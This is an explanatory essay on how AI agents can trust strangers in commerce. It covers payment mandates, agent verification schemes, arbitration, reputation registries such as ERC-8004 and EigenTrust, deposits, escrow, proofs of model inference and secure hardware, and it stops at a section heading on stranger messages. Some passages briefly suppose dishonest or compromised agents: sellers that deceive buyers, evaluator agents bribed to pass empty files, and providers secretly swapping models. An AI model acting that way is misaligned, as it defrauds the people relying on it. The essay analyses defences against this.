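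Mastercard developed Verifiable Intent with Google. It is compatible with AP2 and adds a stronger link between the buyer and the card. According to the Legal Context Protocol's documentation, the card issuer signs the first layer, a credential that ties the consumer to the card for about a year, and the consumer signs the second, which sets limits for the agent. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)*, a draft at version 0.1, presents the result as a tamper-evident chain of evidence that the agent stayed within those limits.

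Each party sees only the data it needs. In the credential format that Verifiable Intent uses, the signer hashes each item together with a random number, then signs the hashes. The holder later reveals some items and their random numbers, and the verifier recomputes their hashes and checks them against the signed ones. The other items remain hidden, but the signature still covers them.

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol applies from the moment an agent arrives at a shop. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* explains how merchants can recognise "Visa-approved" agents, which sign their requests much as in Web Bot Auth. The signature also covers whether the agent is browsing or paying, so nobody can turn a request to browse into a request to pay. VentureBeat reports that merchants check the signature against Visa's registry of approved agents. The agent can also send payment details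 and data showing whether its user already has an account with the merchant.

A successful check shows only that Visa approved whoever holds the key. Visa claims it also shows that the request comes from a trustworthy source, but for that the merchant is relying on Visa's judgement. In its guide for merchants, Visa does not offer to pay if that judgement is wrong.

The FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, has taken over part of this work. Its chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, writes that Google has contributed AP2 and Mastercard has contributed Verifiable Intent. A payments group with chairs from Visa and Mastercard will build specifications on them. A second group, with chairs from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, will work on how users authorise agents and how services verify that authorisation. FIDO also runs certification programmes that test whether products follow its specifications.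 A certificate would show that a company's software handles mandates correctly, but not that the company sells good files.

### Terms and arbitration

A buyer with perfect evidence still needs to know which rules apply and where to complain. The American Arbitration Association, which has helped companies settle disputes for a century, introduced the Legal Context Protocol for this purpose. Biometric Update's *‘Age of agentics’ prompts flurry of tools for governance, accountability* describes it as a way for agents to find and verify legal terms, consent and arrangements for disputes. For example, the data seller could publish terms that specify the governing law and an arbitrator, and the parties would keep a verifiable record that the buyer's agent accepted those terms.

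Any organisation with a web server can use the Legal Context Protocol, without a blockchain or an intermediary in the transaction. The AAA launched it with the technology company Integra Ledger and a coalition that includes Google, IBM and Circle, and control is supposed to pass to a neutral foundation. The protocol is not yet fully integrated with every payment protocol, and its documentation lists a clean connection to Visa's as future work.

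The AAA offers a forum for disputes but does not vouch for the seller's honesty. The forum is useful if the case costs less than the loss and the seller has money to collect. Conventional arbitration makes no sense for a $20 dispute. Bridget McCormack, the AAA's president, wants to resolve disputes "at machine speed", which would solve the cost problem. An award against an anonymous seller who has already spent the money would still be worthless, so arbitration works best with a card network, escrow service or other party that can return the payment.

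### What makes a vouch worth having

A vouch without liability changes only the buyer's estimate of p, the probability that the seller is honest. How far it does so depends on how many dishonest sellers the voucher turns away. Suppose the buyer starts at p = 0.7, below the 0.8 she needs for the $20 file, and the voucher approves 95% of honest sellers. If it also approves 40% of dishonest ones, its approval raises p to

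(0.7 × 0.95) / (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.40) ≈ 0.85,

and she should buy. If it approves 80% of dishonest sellers, p rises only to about 0.73, and she should not. The buyer usually can't see these approval rates. A voucher that earns a fee for each approval also has a reason to let the second one drift upwards.

A voucher can instead repay $15 of a lost $20, which lowers the required probability from 0.8 to 0.5. The buyer can then go ahead at p = 0.7 without believing anything the voucher tells her about the seller, as long as she believes the voucher will pay.

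The buyer can also learn about p from the price of such a guarantee. A voucher that charges 75 cents expects to pay out $15 × (1 − p), so it loses money on average unless p is at least 0.95. The fee raises the buyer's threshold slightly, to 0.575. If she already knew that p was 0.95, the guarantee would gain her nothing on average, because the fee would equal the expected refund. The guarantee is valuable because the voucher knows more about the seller than she does and loses money if it is wrong.

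Guarantees also attract false claims. Online merchants suffer from "friendly fraud", in which customers dispute purchases they made. If one in twenty buyers who received a good file claims that it was empty, the break-even fee nearly doubles, to $1.46. A guarantor therefore needs evidence of what the seller delivered, which AP2's mandates do not contain.

By this test, card payments are the strongest form of vouching because the refund rules already exist. A Cloudflare listing is weaker. Verifying bad agents hurts Cloudflare's reputation, but Biometric Update notes that websites still absorb most of the cost. Banks aren't offering to cover it, and Search Engine Journal reports that Bank of America tells customers they are responsible for whatever an agent does with their login. In a survey of 2,026 American adults by the fraud-prevention firm SEON, however, 65% said they would hold the company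 behind the agent responsible for fraud.

Intermediaries may be cautious about vouching partly because they have little experience to help them price a guarantee. DoorDash handled 993 million orders in the third quarter of 2026, but its chief executive says it has had "maybe several hundred" from outside agents in total.

### Concentration, fees and conflicts of interest

If most sites rely on one company's list, that company largely decides which agents can use the web, and an agent without a sponsor may not get in. positiveblue makes this complaint about Cloudflare's earlier signed agents programme in *Cloudflare's Signed Agents System Criticized as Internet Gatekeeping*, calling it a vendor's approval system rather than an internet protocol.

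Cloudflare replies that it wants open standards and that websites decide whom to admit. Its *Building an open Agentic Internet* promises tools that work across the open internet rather than inside one platform. Becker also argues that agents that follow the rules need more access, because otherwise users will turn to agents that break them.

These replies are reasonable, but Cloudflare alone decides whom it verifies, even though the signature standard is open and anyone can sign a request. Its defaults also matter because many site owners never change them. Engadget's *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web* reports that since 15 September 2026, new domains on Cloudflare have blocked agents on pages with advertisements unless the owner chooses otherwise.

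The objection about fees comes mainly from Indicio, which sells a rival product based on verifiable credentials. Biometric Update's *Indicio* summarises the company's argument that whoever runs a central list sees every booking a traveller's agent makes, can charge for each check, and can strand the agent if the system goes down. Mastercard and the AAA have published their specifications under open licences, but this does not make the services behind them free. If a buyer pays two cents for a file worth two and a half cents to them, a one-cent charge per check wipes out the half-cent gain. Small purchases therefore need a flat subscription or a vouch that the parties can reuse without going back to the issuer. Selective disclosure answers part of the privacy complaint, but a company that approves each payment will still see that a payment took place.

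Many of the intermediaries proposed to vouch also have something to sell. Cloudflare hosts agents, blocks them for its customers and has announced Cloudflare Wallets, which agents can use to pay. Tools for Humanity owns one of the credentials that would satisfy the "unique" tier of the framework it is promoting, although a government ID would also qualify. Engadget points out that Amazon blocks rival shopping agents on its own site while its Buy for Me feature shops on other companies' sites. Amazon says it is protecting customers' data, and it may have both that motive and a commercial one.

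PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions* questions whether one company's framework can become the industry's standard. Handing the specifications to FIDO is the best answer so far, because competitors can now help write them. But representatives of Visa and Mastercard chair the payments group, and neither company has much reason to make it easier for agents to pay without a card.

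## The case for open reputation, peer vouching and deposits

Card networks and marketplaces can vouch for strangers largely because they keep records of people's past behavior. Advocates of open reputation want anyone to be able to read and add to such records, so that no company decides who may trade. They argue that a seller that would lose future customers by cheating will usually be honest, even towards a buyer it will never meet again. A seller without a record could put down a deposit or ask other participants to vouch for it.

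### Honesty between people who meet once

Two traders who deal with each other every week have an obvious reason to be honest. *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) showed that people who rarely meet the same partner twice can have the same reason, provided that other traders learn how they behaved.

In their model, each trade is a prisoner's dilemma. Both sides do better if both are honest than if both cheat, but in a single meeting each does better by cheating, whatever the other does. Suppose the $20 data file costs the seller $15 to produce, and an honest trade earns each side $5. A seller that takes the money and delivers nothing gains $20, and the buyer loses $20. Because the model is symmetrical, assume that a buyer who cheats also gains $20 and the seller loses $20. Assume too that neither gains anything if both cheat.

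Now suppose the traders change partners after every trade, and everyone knows what everyone else did in the previous one. Each trader must deal honestly unless its partner broke the rules in that previous trade, in which case it must cheat that partner. The offender must deal honestly while being cheated, and then returns to good standing. A trader who fails to punish an offender becomes an offender too.

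Write δ for the value today of a dollar earned in the next trade. A trader who cheats gains an extra $15 now, but then loses $20 in the next trade instead of earning $5. Cheating doesn't pay if 25δ ≥ 15, so δ must be at least 0.6. An offender must also prefer accepting its punishment to cheating back. Accepting costs $20 now and makes the next trade $25 better, so δ must be at least 0.8. In general, if an honest trade earns each side 1, cheating an honest partner earns α, and the victim loses β, the rule holds when

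δ ≥ max[β / (1 + β), (α − 1) / (1 + β)].

Under this condition, nobody gains by breaking the rule, no matter how the traders are matched. When trades follow each other quickly, δ is close to 1, so an agent that sells files all day would meet the condition easily. But it must keep the same identity, because a seller that can return under a new name escapes the punishment.

### The law merchant

The model makes the demanding assumption that everybody knows what everybody did. Milgrom and colleagues think the main obstacle to reputation in a large community is the cost of spreading this information, and that medieval merchants overcame it with private judges. These judges applied a commercial code called the "law merchant". Truth on the Market's *‘The Law Merchant,’ by Milgrom, North, & Weingast* (2025) describes the judge in their model as both a central ledger and an adjudicator.

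1. Before a trade, each party pays the judge a small fee to find out whether the other has failed to pay an earlier judgment.
2. If neither has, they trade.
3. A trader whose partner cheated can complain to the judge, but only if it made the query in step 1.
4. The judge hears the evidence and may award damages.
5. The loser chooses whether to pay, since the judge has no police.
6. The judge records any unpaid award and reports it to later partners who ask, and they stop dealing honestly with the defaulter.

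Traders therefore don't need to know anyone's full history. They need the answer to one question about one partner.

Suppose the fee is 50 cents and the judge awards a cheated buyer $20. Complaining must cost the buyer less than $20, or it won't complain. The award must exceed the seller's $15 gain from cheating, or the seller can pay the damages and still profit. The seller's future trade must also be worth more than the award, or the seller will leave without paying. At $4.50 per trade after the fee, this takes at least five more trades, and slightly more if the seller discounts the future. Milgrom and colleagues' general condition is that the costs of queries, evidence, judging and payment must not be too high relative to the frequency and profitability of trade.

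Under the rule in step 3, buyers make queries so that they can complain, and these queries also make cheats lose business. The judge earns fees even when there are no disputes. A judge could still extort money by threatening to damage an honest trader's record, and Milgrom and colleagues show only that the system survives some such threats.

The history is disputed. Edwards and Ogilvie, in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, found that public institutions, rather than private judges, enforced contracts at the fairs that inspired the model. If they are right, the fairs are poor evidence that traders can do without a state, though the model's reasoning about incentives doesn't depend on the fairs. The model also gives one judge the authority to keep the record and decide who cheated, even though anyone may trade. Software can keep the record much more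 easily than it can decide who cheated.

### ERC-8004's three registries

ERC-8004 provides the record-keeping. It runs on Ethereum and compatible blockchains, which are distributed ledgers that no single operator can rewrite. Its rules are in smart contracts, which are programs that run on the ledger. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) published the first draft of *ERC-8004* in August 2025 because they thought A2A assumed that agents already trusted each other. The standard is still a draft, but its identity and reputation registries went live on Ethereum in January 2026 and now run on more than twenty networks, according to *What is ERC-8004?* (Singh, 2026), a guide from the blockchain infrastructure company Alchemy.

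| Registry | What it contains | Who can write to it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A numbered token for each agent, with a link to a file that gives its description and addresses | Anyone can register an agent; its owner or the owner's delegates can change the entry |
| Reputation | A number, up to two tags such as "quality" or "speed", and an optional link to a report | Anyone except the agent's owner and operators; only the author can withdraw a rating, but anyone can reply to it |
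| Validation | A request to check a piece of work, and a score from 0 to 100 | The agent's owner or operator makes the request; only the validator named in it can answer |

The official deployment of ERC-8004 does not include the validation registry. Singh reports that the registry's developers withdrew it for rework, so in practice ERC-8004 now consists of identities and ratings.

Suppose a buyer's agent has bought the $20 file and wants to rate the seller. Its software sends the reputation registry a transaction with the seller's number, a value such as 90, and the tag "quality". The registry's contract checks the identity registry to see whether the sender controls the seller, and rejects the rating if so. The contract takes the buyer's address from the transaction. Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Reputation Registry* (2026) explains that this stops anyone from posting in another party's name without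 that party's key. The buyer can attach a longer report, with a hash that reveals later changes, and the report can include proof of an x402 payment. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that if the buyer later withdraws the rating, the contract marks it as withdrawn but never deletes it. The seller can reply, for instance with evidence of a refund.

A payment receipt makes a review more credible because it shows that money changed hands, though not that the file was any good. In the launch discussion of *ERC-8004*, its proposers said they decided not to require receipts because some services are free and others take payment elsewhere, but they encourage reviewers to include one.

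A draft of Ethereum's *ERC-8004* required reviewers to have the seller's signed authorisation, which in principle let a seller refuse it to a customer who might complain. The deployed version dropped this requirement, so people who never bought anything can also post ratings. This was probably the right choice, because a public record of complaints is not very useful if sellers choose who can complain, but it leaves readers with more filtering to do.

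### Why there is no official score

Suppose one customer has given the seller fifty ratings of 95, and ten other customers have each given it one rating of 60. The average of all sixty ratings is 89. If each customer counts once, the average is 63. A buyer may want to ignore the repeat customer, or may regard the fifty purchases as the best evidence available.

ERC-8004 lets whoever reads the ratings decide how much each one counts. Its proposers expected that nobody would rely on a single rating and that readers would filter and weight ratings by who gave them, which is difficult to do on the ledger. One commenter in the launch discussion warned that a single official score would encourage monopoly. Another argued that trust always runs from one party to another, so Alice and Charlie may reasonably trust Bob to different degrees, and Alice may trust him with one task but not another.

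Quicknode's service averages the ratings under each tag, counts how many different customers left them, and gives less weight to addresses with little history. A competitor could use the same ratings but count only those with receipts. Most buyers will probably rely on a service like these, and a popular one could become nearly as powerful as a marketplace. But rivals can recalculate its results from the same public data, which they can't do with a marketplace's private records.

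### EigenTrust

Readers who weight ratings by who gave them need a way to rate the raters. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina) proposes one for file-sharing networks, where strangers often uploaded fake files. Under this method, an agent's ratings count for more if other agents rate it highly, and those agents' ratings count according to their own scores.

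Suppose agents A, B and C sell files to one another. Each agent's local rating of a seller is the number of good purchases it has made from that seller minus the number of bad ones. A's ratings are 6 for B and 2 for C. B's are 5 for A and −3 for C. C's are 4 for both A and B. EigenTrust replaces negative ratings with zero, then divides each agent's ratings by their sum so that they add up to 1. This prevents an agent from helping its friends simply by giving them enormous ratings.

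| | Trust in A | Trust in B | Trust in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| From A | – | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| From B | 1 | – | 0 |
| From C | 0.5 | 0.5 | – |

Call the share that agent j gives to agent k cⱼₖ. Everyone starts with an equal score of 1/3. In each round, agent k's new score is the sum of the shares it receives, each multiplied by the giver's current score:

tₖ(new) = Σⱼ cⱼₖ tⱼ.

A's score after one round is therefore 1 × 1/3 + 0.5 × 1/3 = 0.5. Repeating the calculation gives the following scores.

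| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.417 | 0.083 |
| 2 | 0.458 | 0.417 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 0.479 | 0.406 | 0.115 |
| Final | 0.471 | 0.412 | 0.118 |

C scores far lower because only A trusts it, and A gives C only a quarter of its trust. The final scores are the principal left eigenvector of the table of shares, which is where the algorithm gets its name.

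The basic version fails if B and C rate only each other. Whatever trust reaches them then never leaves, and A ends with a score of zero however good its files are. Kamvar and colleagues therefore choose some agents to trust from the start and return a fixed fraction a of all trust to them in every round. If p is the list of these agents' shares and C is the table above, then

t(new) = (1 − a)Cᵀt + ap.

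With A as the only pre-trusted agent and a = 0.2, the scores in the original example become 0.53, 0.36 and 0.11. If B and C rate only each other, A now gets 0.2, but they still share 0.8. This three-agent example is a hard case for the method because A has no honest agent to rate. Kamvar and colleagues report that the method greatly reduced fake downloads in simulations of larger networks, even when up to 70% of participants colluded.

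"The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks" calls the pre-trusted agents essential and suggests choosing very few of them, such as the network's designers. Somebody therefore still has to decide whom to trust first. If ratings are public, each buyer could run the calculation from its own list of pre-trusted agents, so buyers would not all have to use the same one.

EigenTrust also assumes that agents who deliver good files give honest ratings, but a good seller may rate its competitors dishonestly. Its scores always add up to 1 across all agents, so they only rank agents and don't give the probability that an agent is honest. A buyer that needs a probability of 0.8 before paying $20 can't compare that with C's score of 0.118 without first finding out how often sellers with similar scores turned out to be honest.

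### PGP's web of trust and Hashimoto's Vouch

In peer vouching, participants say whom they would accept, which can help a seller with few ratings. The best-known attempt is the web of trust in PGP, an encryption program that Phil Zimmermann released in 1991. Alice meets Bob, checks his identity documents and signs his public key. Carol has never met Bob, but if she knows Alice's key and trusts Alice to check carefully, her software can accept his key. GnuPG, a free program of the same kind, by default accepts a key signed by one person the user fully trusts or three the user partly trusts.

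The web of trust stayed small mainly because it required a lot of work. People had to meet, compare keys and decide how careful each acquaintance was, and most email users saw little reason to do this. Two strangers often had no chain of signatures between them, and even when they did, the signatures showed only whose key was whose. The published signatures also revealed who knew whom, and in 2019 vandals attached so many signatures to some people's keys on public servers that the keys became unusable.

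A PGP signature was informative partly because Alice had taken the trouble to meet Bob. Agents could sign and check keys with almost no effort, but Carol would learn very little from an automatic signature by a program that checked nothing.

Mitchell Hashimoto, a co-founder of the software company HashiCorp, released Vouch in 2026 for the narrower purpose of screening contributors to open-source projects. AI tools had made it easy to send projects large numbers of poor contributions, and maintainers were spending their time rejecting them. A project that uses Vouch keeps a text file of the people its maintainers vouch for and those they denounce. Software checks each contributor against the file, and the project can turn away anyone who isn't vouched for. Each project sets its own criteria and can import other projects' lists, so a good contributor doesn't have to start again at each one.

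Vouch avoids some of PGP's difficulties because a maintainer doesn't need to see a passport, and only has to judge whether a person is worth dealing with, often from work that is already public. Its lists are also local, so a project that misjudges someone doesn't exclude them from other projects. This is less helpful to a data seller whose buyers are scattered and never talk to each other.

A proposal on Ethereum's standards site would let software read vouches directly. Holders of names in the Ethereum Name Service, which gives readable names to blockchain addresses, could publish how much they trust another name. Anyone who later acquired a name would inherit the trust placed in it. The proposal recommends short expiry dates to limit this risk.

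Several vouches are better than one only if they are independent. Suppose an honest seller is 1.6 times as likely as a dishonest one to get each vouch. A single vouch moves a buyer's odds that the seller is honest from even to 1.6 to 1, well short of the 4 to 1 needed for the $20 file. Three independent vouches move them to about 4.1 to 1, which is just enough. If the second and third vouches were copied from the first, the odds are still 1.6 to 1.

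### When a deposit deters cheating

Milgrom and colleagues describe a good reputation as a bond that a trader forfeits by cheating. A newcomer has no such bond, but it can post one in cash. If D is the deposit, q the probability that someone detects the cheating and proves it, and g what the seller gains by cheating instead of dealing honestly, the deposit deters a seller who cares only about money when

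qD > g.

For the $20 file, g is $15. The deposit must exceed $30 if half of all cheating leads to a forfeit, and $150 if only one case in ten does. An honest seller gets the deposit back and loses only the use of the money in the meantime, which at 5% a year costs about 14 cents for $150 over a week. A dishonest seller expects to lose much more, so willingness to post the deposit is some evidence of honesty.

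One deposit can't safely back an unlimited number of sales. A seller that cheats a hundred buyers at once gains an extra $1,500, so a $150 deposit wouldn't deter it even if detection were certain. The contract that holds the deposit therefore has to cap the seller's outstanding sales or require a larger deposit as those sales grow.

Mistakes by whoever judges the breach also hurt honest sellers. If an honest seller earns $5 on the file and has a $150 deposit at stake, a one-in-thirty chance of losing the deposit unfairly wipes out its expected profit. Larger deposits can make up for poor detection, but only if wrongful forfeits are rare. A buyer who stood to receive the $150 for complaining about a $20 file would be tempted to lie, so it is safer to refund the $20 and destroy the rest.

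ERC-8004 does not specify who judges a piece of work, and it leaves the rules for forfeiting deposits ("slashing") to separate services. De Rossi and colleagues suggest that the validator could be a single trusted agent, a committee in which a set number of members must agree, or a service whose own members have deposits at risk. In the discussion of ERC-8004, one project described a dispute process for AI computations in which anyone can challenge a result for 24 hours, or up to 48 if the network is congested. After that, anyone can make the result final.

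A short challenge period works if the buyer can spot the problem immediately, as with an empty file. If the file contains invented figures that the buyer discovers only after a month, the seller will already have withdrawn its deposit. A committee may also fail to tell invented figures from real ones. The case for deposits is therefore strongest for breaches that are quick to notice and easy to prove.

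### Why advocates want a public ledger

Many companies run ratings and deposits on their own servers. Advocates of a public ledger give three main reasons for not leaving these systems to companies.

Open reputation lets a seller take its record elsewhere. A marketplace owns its ratings, as Quicknode (2026) points out, so a seller that leaves has to start again, whereas any service can read and display a rating on a public ledger. A marketplace can also invent or delete ratings, which no single operator of a blockchain can do. But portability is incomplete. Singh notes that an agent registered on one blockchain starts from zero on another. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposed addition, would link an agent's identities across chains. Singh also warns that an owner can sell an ERC-8004 identity along with its good record, which TAP would address by making the main identity non-transferable.

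Agents can take part without anyone's permission. CryptoSlate quotes Ethereum's official account as saying that the standard lets AI services "interoperate without gatekeepers". This appeals most to people whom intermediaries serve badly, such as a small developer whose agent has no sponsor. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, points out that in conventional finance, software can't become a counterparty until someone opens an account and passes identity checks. On a public blockchain, an address controlled by software can already trade. Gong adds that this easier access doesn't increase safety.

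Software can also act on ratings without an employee approving each sale. The first draft of ERC-8004 kept ratings off the ledger, and several developers objected in the launch discussion that smart contracts would not be able to read them. The deployed version stores each rating's value and tags where contracts can read them. A contract that holds a buyer's payment could, for example, require a $150 deposit from a new seller and $30 from one with a hundred good ratings from customers the buyer trusts. The contract would apply the same rule to false ratings, so its author has to decide in advance whose ratings count.

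## The case for checking the transaction instead of the agent

Ratings and deposits are useful only if someone can check what a seller delivered. If someone can check before the seller gets the money, the buyer may not need to know who the seller is or how it has behaved in the past. People buy houses from strangers this way, with a lawyer or an escrow company holding the money until the seller hands over the title.

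Advocates of this approach argue that a seller's name and record are only indirect evidence of the quality of the next file, and that it's better to inspect the file itself. A newcomer with good data could then make a sale on its first day, and a well-known company that has quietly switched to a worse model could no longer rely on its reputation to make sales.

### ARIA's programme

ARIA's *Scaling Trust Call for proposals* (2026) sets out a £49.8 million programme to build tools that let agents deal securely with each other in untrusted environments. *Scaling Trust* (2026), ARIA's thesis behind the programme, argues that a good representative must share its user's preferences (alignment), be capable enough for the task (intelligence), and be able to deal with agents that have competing goals (coordination). The AI industry already works on alignment and intelligence. ARIA thinks it can make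 headway on coordination separately, "even with 'stupid' and 'misaligned' agents".

Checking the transaction can plausibly replace checking the agent on the other side. If a contract pays only for a good file, then a seller goes unpaid whether it lies, its model makes up figures, or a hacker controls it, and the buyer doesn't have to work out which of these happened.

It is less plausible for the buyer's own agent, which has to define what counts as a good file. If the user wants recent sales data and her agent writes a test that checks only the date, useless numbers with the right date will pass. ARIA partly accepts this. It is funding tools that turn users' vague wishes into precise policies, and its open questions include how to avoid losing control when an agent pursues a badly specified goal. But a buyer can at least choose and test its own agent, which it can't do with a stranger's.

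ARIA describes its goal as infrastructure for agents to enter into contracts "securely, programmatically, at scale, and without intermediaries". It uses "contract" broadly, to include security protocols as well as legal agreements. Cheap contracts would make very small bargains worthwhile. For example, a delivery vehicle's agent could pay residents' agents a two-pence pollution fee for entering their street, a sum too small to justify hiring a lawyer. ARIA also wants agents to deal with each other directly, so that they don't all have to go through a few platforms that set the rules, charge fees and see every deal.

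### Escrow with inspection

Escrow is the simplest of the tools. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in agent commerce, describes ERC-8183, a draft Ethereum standard from March 2026 with a client, a provider and an evaluator. For the $20 data file, the procedure would go roughly as follows.

1. The buyer opens a job that describes the file and names the seller and an evaluator.
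2. The buyer pays $20 into a smart contract, which holds it.
3. The seller submits the file.
4. The evaluator inspects the file, and the contract either pays the seller or refunds the buyer.

Suppose the inspection costs $1, which the buyer pays whether or not the file passes. An honest sale now gains her G = 25 − 20 − 1 = $4, and a dishonest one loses her only the fee, so L = $1. The probability of honesty she needs falls from 0.8 to

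L / (G + L) = 1 / (4 + 1) = 0.2.

The buyer can deal with a seller that is probably dishonest and still come out ahead on average. Escrow should also deter some dishonest sellers, because those with nothing to sell no longer get paid.

These figures assume a perfect inspector. If the inspector passes a fraction m of bad files, the buyer's expected loss from a dishonest seller is 1 + 20m, and she needs

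p > (1 + 20m) / (5 + 20m).

The buyer's threshold rises to 0.43 if the inspector misses one bad file in ten, and to 0.8, the same as without escrow, if it misses three in four.

A dishonest seller could also offer the evaluator $10 to pass an empty file. Mao and colleagues warn that an evaluator agent is a new target for attackers. The buyer therefore still has to trust the evaluator. One evaluator, like other intermediaries, is easier to investigate than thousands of sellers, but it judges a file rather than deciding who may trade.

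Escrow for agents is not yet widespread. Virtuals, a platform for AI agents, has a protocol in which agents sign their terms, put payment and goods into escrow, wait for an evaluation and then settle. But Mao and colleagues report that ERC-8183's proposers counted more than $3 million in trades between agents on Virtuals that used neither escrow nor verification. Nobody has audited this figure.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

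A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. It can replace the inspector for some goods, such as a file that should contain 10,000 temperature readings, each signed by a weather station.

1. The seller encrypts the file and sends it to the buyer, together with a hash of the decryption key.
2. The seller attaches a proof that the key with this hash unlocks a file containing 10,000 correctly signed readings.
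3. The buyer checks the proof and puts $20 into a smart contract that will pay the seller for a key with this hash.
4. The seller reveals the key to collect the money, and the buyer uses it to open the file.

Neither side has to act first and trust the other to follow through. Bitcoin developers call this a zero-knowledge contingent payment. It proves that the file passes the test, but not that the weather station's thermometer worked or that the readings are worth $20 to this buyer.

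Proofs can also cover the work of an AI model. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models' Identities* (2026), Anthropic wants such proofs because a routing service might secretly substitute a cheaper model, or an attacker might alter the reply, and the user can't reliably tell from the text. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that participants at a workshop held by the research organisation FAR.AI concluded that proving which version of a model is running looks feasible and commercially useful. Such a proof would reveal when a company changes its agent's model but keeps the same name and keys.

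*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes one such system. The provider first publishes a hash that commits it to the model's weights. For each reply, it also commits to the intermediate numbers in the calculation. The software expresses each step of the calculation as an equation that these numbers must satisfy, then turns the equations into claims about polynomials. Two different one-variable polynomials of degree d can agree on at most d points, so a false claim tested at a point chosen at random from N possibilities passes with probability at most d/N. Sable draws the random points for this part of the proof from about 2¹²⁴ possibilities, so cheating has practically no chance of success.

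The proof needs an exact calculation, but ordinary models use floating-point arithmetic, whose results vary slightly with the hardware and the number of requests it handles at once. Solberg therefore converts the model to whole-number arithmetic, so a buyer would get a proof about a slightly different model. On one standard set of texts, the original and converted versions of a 32-billion-parameter model agreed on the most likely next token (a word or part of one) 86.3% of the time.

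And the model may still be wrong. If it invents a court case, the proof will confirm that this model invented it.

### Remote attestation by secure hardware

Secure hardware gives a similar assurance for much less computation. The chip encrypts a program's memory with keys that the machine's operator does not have. When the program starts, the chip computes a hash of the software, known as a measurement, and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The buyer's agent sends data only after checking the signature and confirming that the measurement matches the program it expects.

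Attestation establishes that a genuine chip loaded a particular program. The buyer still needs a reason to think the program is good, such as published source code that experts have reviewed. The buyer also has to trust the manufacturer and the chip's resistance to attack.

The chip's limited resistance to physical attack is a bigger problem with strangers than with established companies. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* points out that Nvidia's own paper on its H100 chip excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from the protection. A hospital that rents machines from a large cloud company may reasonably accept this. But an unknown seller may own the machine and can take it apart in private, so the protection is weakest against the party the buyer is worried about. The buyer could insist on a machine in a reputable data centre, but would then rely on an intermediary again.

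### What proofs and attestation cost

In November 2025, *DiFR* (2025), a paper on checking the output of language models, called zero-knowledge proofs impractical for production. Proving has since become much faster. In November 2026, Anthropic and its collaborators released FlashProve, a prototype that Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model used with FlashProve. At FlashProve's speed, 1,000 tokens take about nine seconds.

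*Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) tested the secure hardware in Nvidia's H100 chips. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) used a newer machine and ran each model on it with the protection on and off.

| Method | Test | Reported cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | 7-billion-parameter model, 2025 | About 2,646 seconds per token | *DiFR* |
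| Proof | FlashProve, 400-billion-parameter model, 2026 | About 110 tokens per second on one chip; 72 to 94 times the cost of ordinary use | Help Net Security |
| Proof | Sable, 32-billion-parameter model, 2026 | 92.5 seconds, or 6.4 cents, for 4,096 tokens; 41 to 50 times the computing time | Solberg |
| Secure hardware | H100 chips, 2025 | 4–8% less output | Chrapek and colleagues |
| Secure hardware | B200 chips, 2026 | 1–3% less output if well configured, 30–40% if not | Asad and Grunseid |

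A cost of 6.4 cents is negligible on a $20 purchase but more than three times the price of a two-cent answer. Secure hardware would add well under a tenth of a cent to that answer. The hardware figures may be incomplete, because Asad and Grunseid did not measure the cost of attestation itself or test whether the protection holds.

Proofs also take time to send and check. FlashProve's proof is nearly 19 megabytes and takes 17 to 21 seconds to check. Sable's is over 100 megabytes and is not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that a similar system would leak a secret model's weights after about 20,000 proofs, so Sable suits public models.

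FlashProve hides the weights, but it handles only 1,024 tokens at a time and does not cover the random sampling that most chatbots use. Solberg, whose system competes with FlashProve, says that each proof checks a single token by default and that an optional mode checks whole replies by a looser standard. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) tries to prove replies from models as companies serve them, with random sampling and ordinary arithmetic. One of these proofs took 450 seconds of chip time for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

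Spot checks are much faster than full proofs. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method in which the provider commits to the whole calculation but reveals only the numbers along one path through the network. The commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds, while an older system takes 388 seconds to produce a full proof for a 7-billion-parameter model. A checker that sees only one path can miss errors elsewhere, so the method works best when providers have something to lose if they are caught cheating.

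### Binding commitments

An agent can make a commitment reliable by giving up its own ability to break it. In a sealed-bid auction, for example, each bidder can publish a hash computed from its bid and a long random number, then reveal both inputs after the deadline. Anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that the bid has not changed. The random number stops rivals from finding the bid by hashing every likely price. A bidder that regrets its bid can still refuse to reveal it, so such auctions often require a deposit.

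ARIA is interested in stronger commitments, including what it calls "verifiable forgetting". A loan applicant could show a lender her financial history and later get proof that the lender's system had deleted it.

This could also help with an old problem in selling information. A buyer can't judge a file without reading it, but has little reason to pay after reading it. The buyer's agent could read the file inside secure hardware, in a program that can send out only "buy" or "don't buy". If the answer is "don't buy", the program erases the file and everything the agent learned from it. The seller checks the program's measurement before handing over the file, so it knows in advance that the program will do this.

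The commitment covers just what happens inside the machine, and it is only as strong as the hardware. Erasing the applicant's records in one place doesn't help if a bank employee has already copied them. The buyer could also send in a hundred agents, each with a different question, and learn a little from each answer.

### Limiting what a stranger's message can do

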